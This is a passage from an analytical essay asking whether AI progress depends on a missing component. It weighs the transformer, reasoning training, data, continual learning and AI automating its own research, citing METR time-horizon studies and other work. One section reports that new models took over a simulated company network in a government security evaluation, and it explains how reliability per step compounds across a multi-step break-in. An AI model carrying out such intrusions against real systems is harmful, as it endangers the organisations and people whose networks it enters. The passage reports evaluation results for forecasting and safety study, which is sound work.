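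These models resemble the inbred guinea pigs of strain 35, which were genetically alike, though some had three toes and others had four. The models are also tiny by current standards. Nobody can afford to train a leading model hundreds of times to see how much of its ability was due to chance.

### How much did the transformer add?

The transformer is probably the best candidate for a missing component in recent AI. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared it with the LSTM, an older design that reads a text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. They trained small models of both kinds, and also removed later improvements from the transformer to see how much each contributed. They measured the savings in computing power, where a twofold saving means reaching the same loss with half the computation.

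Most of the later improvements each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. In small models, all the changes together, including the switch to the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying their separate effects gave a factor of 21.7. By Muller's logic, one reason for the discrepancy may be that some parts have come to depend on each other. Removing either of two such parts loses the same gain, so a researcher who removes parts one at a time can count that gain twice.

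The transformer's advantage varied with the target and the computing power. In the small experiments, it was 8-fold for an easy target and 29-fold for a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that it was about 77-fold with the computing power of 2017, then extrapolated to 2023.

| Change since the LSTM | Saving at 2023 scale | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to the transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
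| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Many smaller improvements | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The shares are logarithmic because the savings multiply. Developers also increased computing power about ten-million-fold over roughly the same decade. On the same logarithmic scale, greater computing power accounts for about two thirds of the combined progress, the transformer for about a quarter, and everything else for less than a tenth. The split is a little artificial, since much of the transformer's benefit came from making the extra computing power more useful. Similarly, the citrate mutation was about twice as beneficial in the bacteria where it arose as in their ancestor.

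A quarter of a decade's progress is a lot for one idea, but the jump was still limited when it arrived. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the computing power used for notable models has grown 4.1-fold per year, so a 77-fold saving was equal to about three years of growth. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) earlier estimated only a sevenfold gain, equal to nearly two years of progress in algorithms. The higher figures come from comparisons with a deliberately plain LSTM, and the one for 2023 is based on models with fewer than 30 million parameters. Better settings for the LSTM might shrink the gap.

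Much of the transformer also existed before 2017. Researchers had added attention to other networks in 2014, introduced shortcut connections between layers in 2015, and developed a method of keeping signals at a steady size in 2016. The transformer combined these parts and removed the step-by-step processing of text, so developers could use far more computing power at once.

Data may matter more than any of the later design changes. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of seven designs and seven collections of text, one of each per year from 2019 to 2025. Training with the newest text was 12 times as efficient as with the oldest, and training with the newest design was 3.7 times as efficient. Design and data hardly interacted. Adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores, so no design produced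 a large gain only when combined with the right data. But Patel and Han think many design changes were mainly meant to keep very large training runs from breaking down, and small models can't show that benefit.

### Training models to reason

Reinforcement learning is a more recent candidate. Developers give a model problems, check its answers, and adjust its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. From 2024, OpenAI and other companies used this method to train models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, about 18 months of improvement came from what the company did after the initial training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase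 in computing power for initial training, an increase that usually takes about 20 months.

Reinforcement learning was decades old when it began to work on language models. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that this happened partly because the models had become good enough to earn some reward. In a thousand attempts, a model that solves a problem once in a million tries will almost certainly produce no successes to reinforce, while one that solves it once in a hundred will produce about ten. This is a real threshold, and crossing it depends on earlier improvements, much as the bacteria's use of citrate depended on potentiating mutations.

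Crossing this threshold sped up progress but didn't produce a single large jump. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, based on how long the task takes skilled people. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought the large increase in reinforcement learning might bring a horizon of eight hours by August 2025. Instead, there were no very large jumps, and horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 before that. *METR time horizons now 10x year* later put growth at about tenfold per year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. Growth was still about tenfold per year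 in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported a doubling every 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

Removing written reasoning has a much larger effect. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models that had to answer immediately. Even GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of only about three minutes, and the horizon for frontier models had doubled roughly once a year since 2019. This figure isn't directly comparable with the horizons of many hours on METR's software tasks, because those tasks are different and models can use tools on them. The result suggests that current models depend heavily on written reasoning, but the size of the loss doesn't show how much written reasoning added when it first appeared.

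Reasoning training has also produced less general gains than the last missing component of general intelligence should. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It found no similar acceleration on a test in which models couldn't use outside tools, though it had little earlier data for comparison.

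### Steady trends and sudden outcomes

The time horizon has risen fairly smoothly since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that it doubled about every seven months up to 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by no more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

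Individual jumps on this scale are hard to interpret. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that the record rose from about five hours to about twelve in two and a half months. The earlier trend would have given six or seven hours. But the 95% confidence interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so that model may have been exactly on trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI systems have almost as much trouble with tasks that take people two minutes as with those that take thirty. A small improvement on tasks in that range can therefore increase a model's horizon severalfold.

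Google DeepMind uses a different measure, an internal index of capability, which had also risen steadily as of October 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. Argon itself scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment.

Real-world results can be much more abrupt. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that two new OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. No earlier model had done this, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. However, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the new models extra access at the start.

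An index can rise steadily while models go abruptly from failing to break into a network to succeeding. A break-in that needs thirty successful steps in a row works 4% of the time if each step is 90% reliable, and 97% of the time if each is 99.9% reliable. The institute's result may or may not have come about this way, since a model can retry a failed step or find a shorter route. Either way, the difficulty of the network set the threshold, and the models didn't need a new component to cross it. A forecaster who knew only the trend would have had trouble predicting which model would succeed first.

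Progress also remains uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so progress on such tasks may be delayed rather than blocked.

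A feedback loop could still turn a smooth trend into a runaway one. In late November, Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) reported that DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. This is hard to reconcile with the October finding. Newsroom America says METR found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

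AI research would pass Fermi's threshold only if each improvement led to at least one more of the same size, even without additional computing power. The pace of research could double without meeting this condition. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the Anthropic findings as strong evidence that AI will automate its own development soon, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A shortage of computing power could limit this acceleration if the best new algorithms help most at larger scales, as the transformer did.

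### Memory and continual learning

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that poor long-term memory and an inability to keep learning may be holding AI back, and that something might "click" once developers fix them. Developers normally stop changing a model's parameters before they release it. The model can still learn from text in its context, which is called in-context learning, but it loses what it learned when that text is removed unless there is some outside record. People, by contrast, are usually much better at a new job after six months.

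Human evolution offers little support for this candidate. Apes remember things for years and learn throughout their lives, and even bumblebees learn new skills from one another, so memory can't be what separated people from other animals. AI could still be missing a part that every animal has, but adding it wouldn't necessarily have the same effect as whatever changed in our ancestors.

Crude substitutes for long-term memory already exist. Chatbots have been able to save notes about their users since 2024, programs can save files to read later, and each new model trains on more recent text. By late 2026, models could do many software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so weak memory hasn't confined them to short jobs. METR's trend in task length also shows no sudden jump so far. But its tests start each task afresh, so they can't measure what a model would gain from months of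 experience with the same work.

In its first paper on time horizons, in 2025, METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in its software as the people who normally maintained it. If continual learning helped an AI system as much as experience helped the maintainers, its time horizon on familiar work might grow by a similar factor, which is 8 to 15 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. This very rough estimate could be too low, because developers could copy what one system learned into thousands of others, or too high, because notes and files already provide part of the benefit. A gain of this size would be a large jump if it came all at once, but improvements to these substitutes for continual learning are likely to provide some of it first.

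### Can engineers keep parts that don't yet pay?

Natural selection can't preserve a useless part for the sake of a later benefit, but engineers can. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of algorithms that make small models worse and large ones better. Suppose an old method's loss falls by 10% with every tenfold increase in computing power. A new method starts with a loss 20% higher, but its loss falls by 15% with each such increase. The new method will overtake the old one once computing power has grown about 1,500-fold. In a population of animals, selection would probably have eliminated a trait with a similar initial disadvantage long before it became useful. An engineer can train a few models of different sizes, compare how quickly each method's loss falls, and save the new method for larger models.

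This foresight can make progress smoother. If developers switch when the two methods are equal, they gain nothing immediately, and the advantage then builds up gradually. A jump occurs if nobody finds the new method until later. If developers discover it when they already have a million times the original computing power, their loss falls by 15% at once, the same reduction they would get by giving the old method more than thirty times as much computing power. Ngo's point about late ideas applies here, because the size of the jump depends on how long everyone overlooked the method.

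AI companies could be more patient with ideas that don't help at first, but they test most ideas on small models because large ones are expensive, and an idea that makes a small model worse may never be tested again. Gundlach and colleagues warn that developers may have trouble recognising important innovations before committing a lot of computing power to them. Training also favours immediate improvement. It adjusts the parameters in whatever direction reduces the loss or earns more reward now, and nothing in this process favours keeping a circuit that will be useful only after another circuit exists. AI development resembles natural selection in both these ways, which supports Christiano's case that usefulness will rise smoothly.

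AI research resembles evolution only up to a point, because people can support an idea for reasons other than its latest score, and evolution has no equivalent of this. A few researchers, for example, kept working on neural networks through the years when most of their field had given up on them.

Automating research could strengthen the preference for quick results. Patel and Han report Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements in training data are the kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error, training a model on each version and comparing the scores. An algorithm that makes small models worse would fail that test. Choosing to pursue it anyway takes a kind of judgement that AI systems were still weak at in November 2026, according to METR.
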